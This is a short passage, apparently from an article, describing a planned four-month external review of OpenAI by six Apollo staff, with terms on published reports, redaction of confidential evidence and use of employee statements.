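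Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 3,800 hours, or 24 times what the team in the earlier example has each month. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
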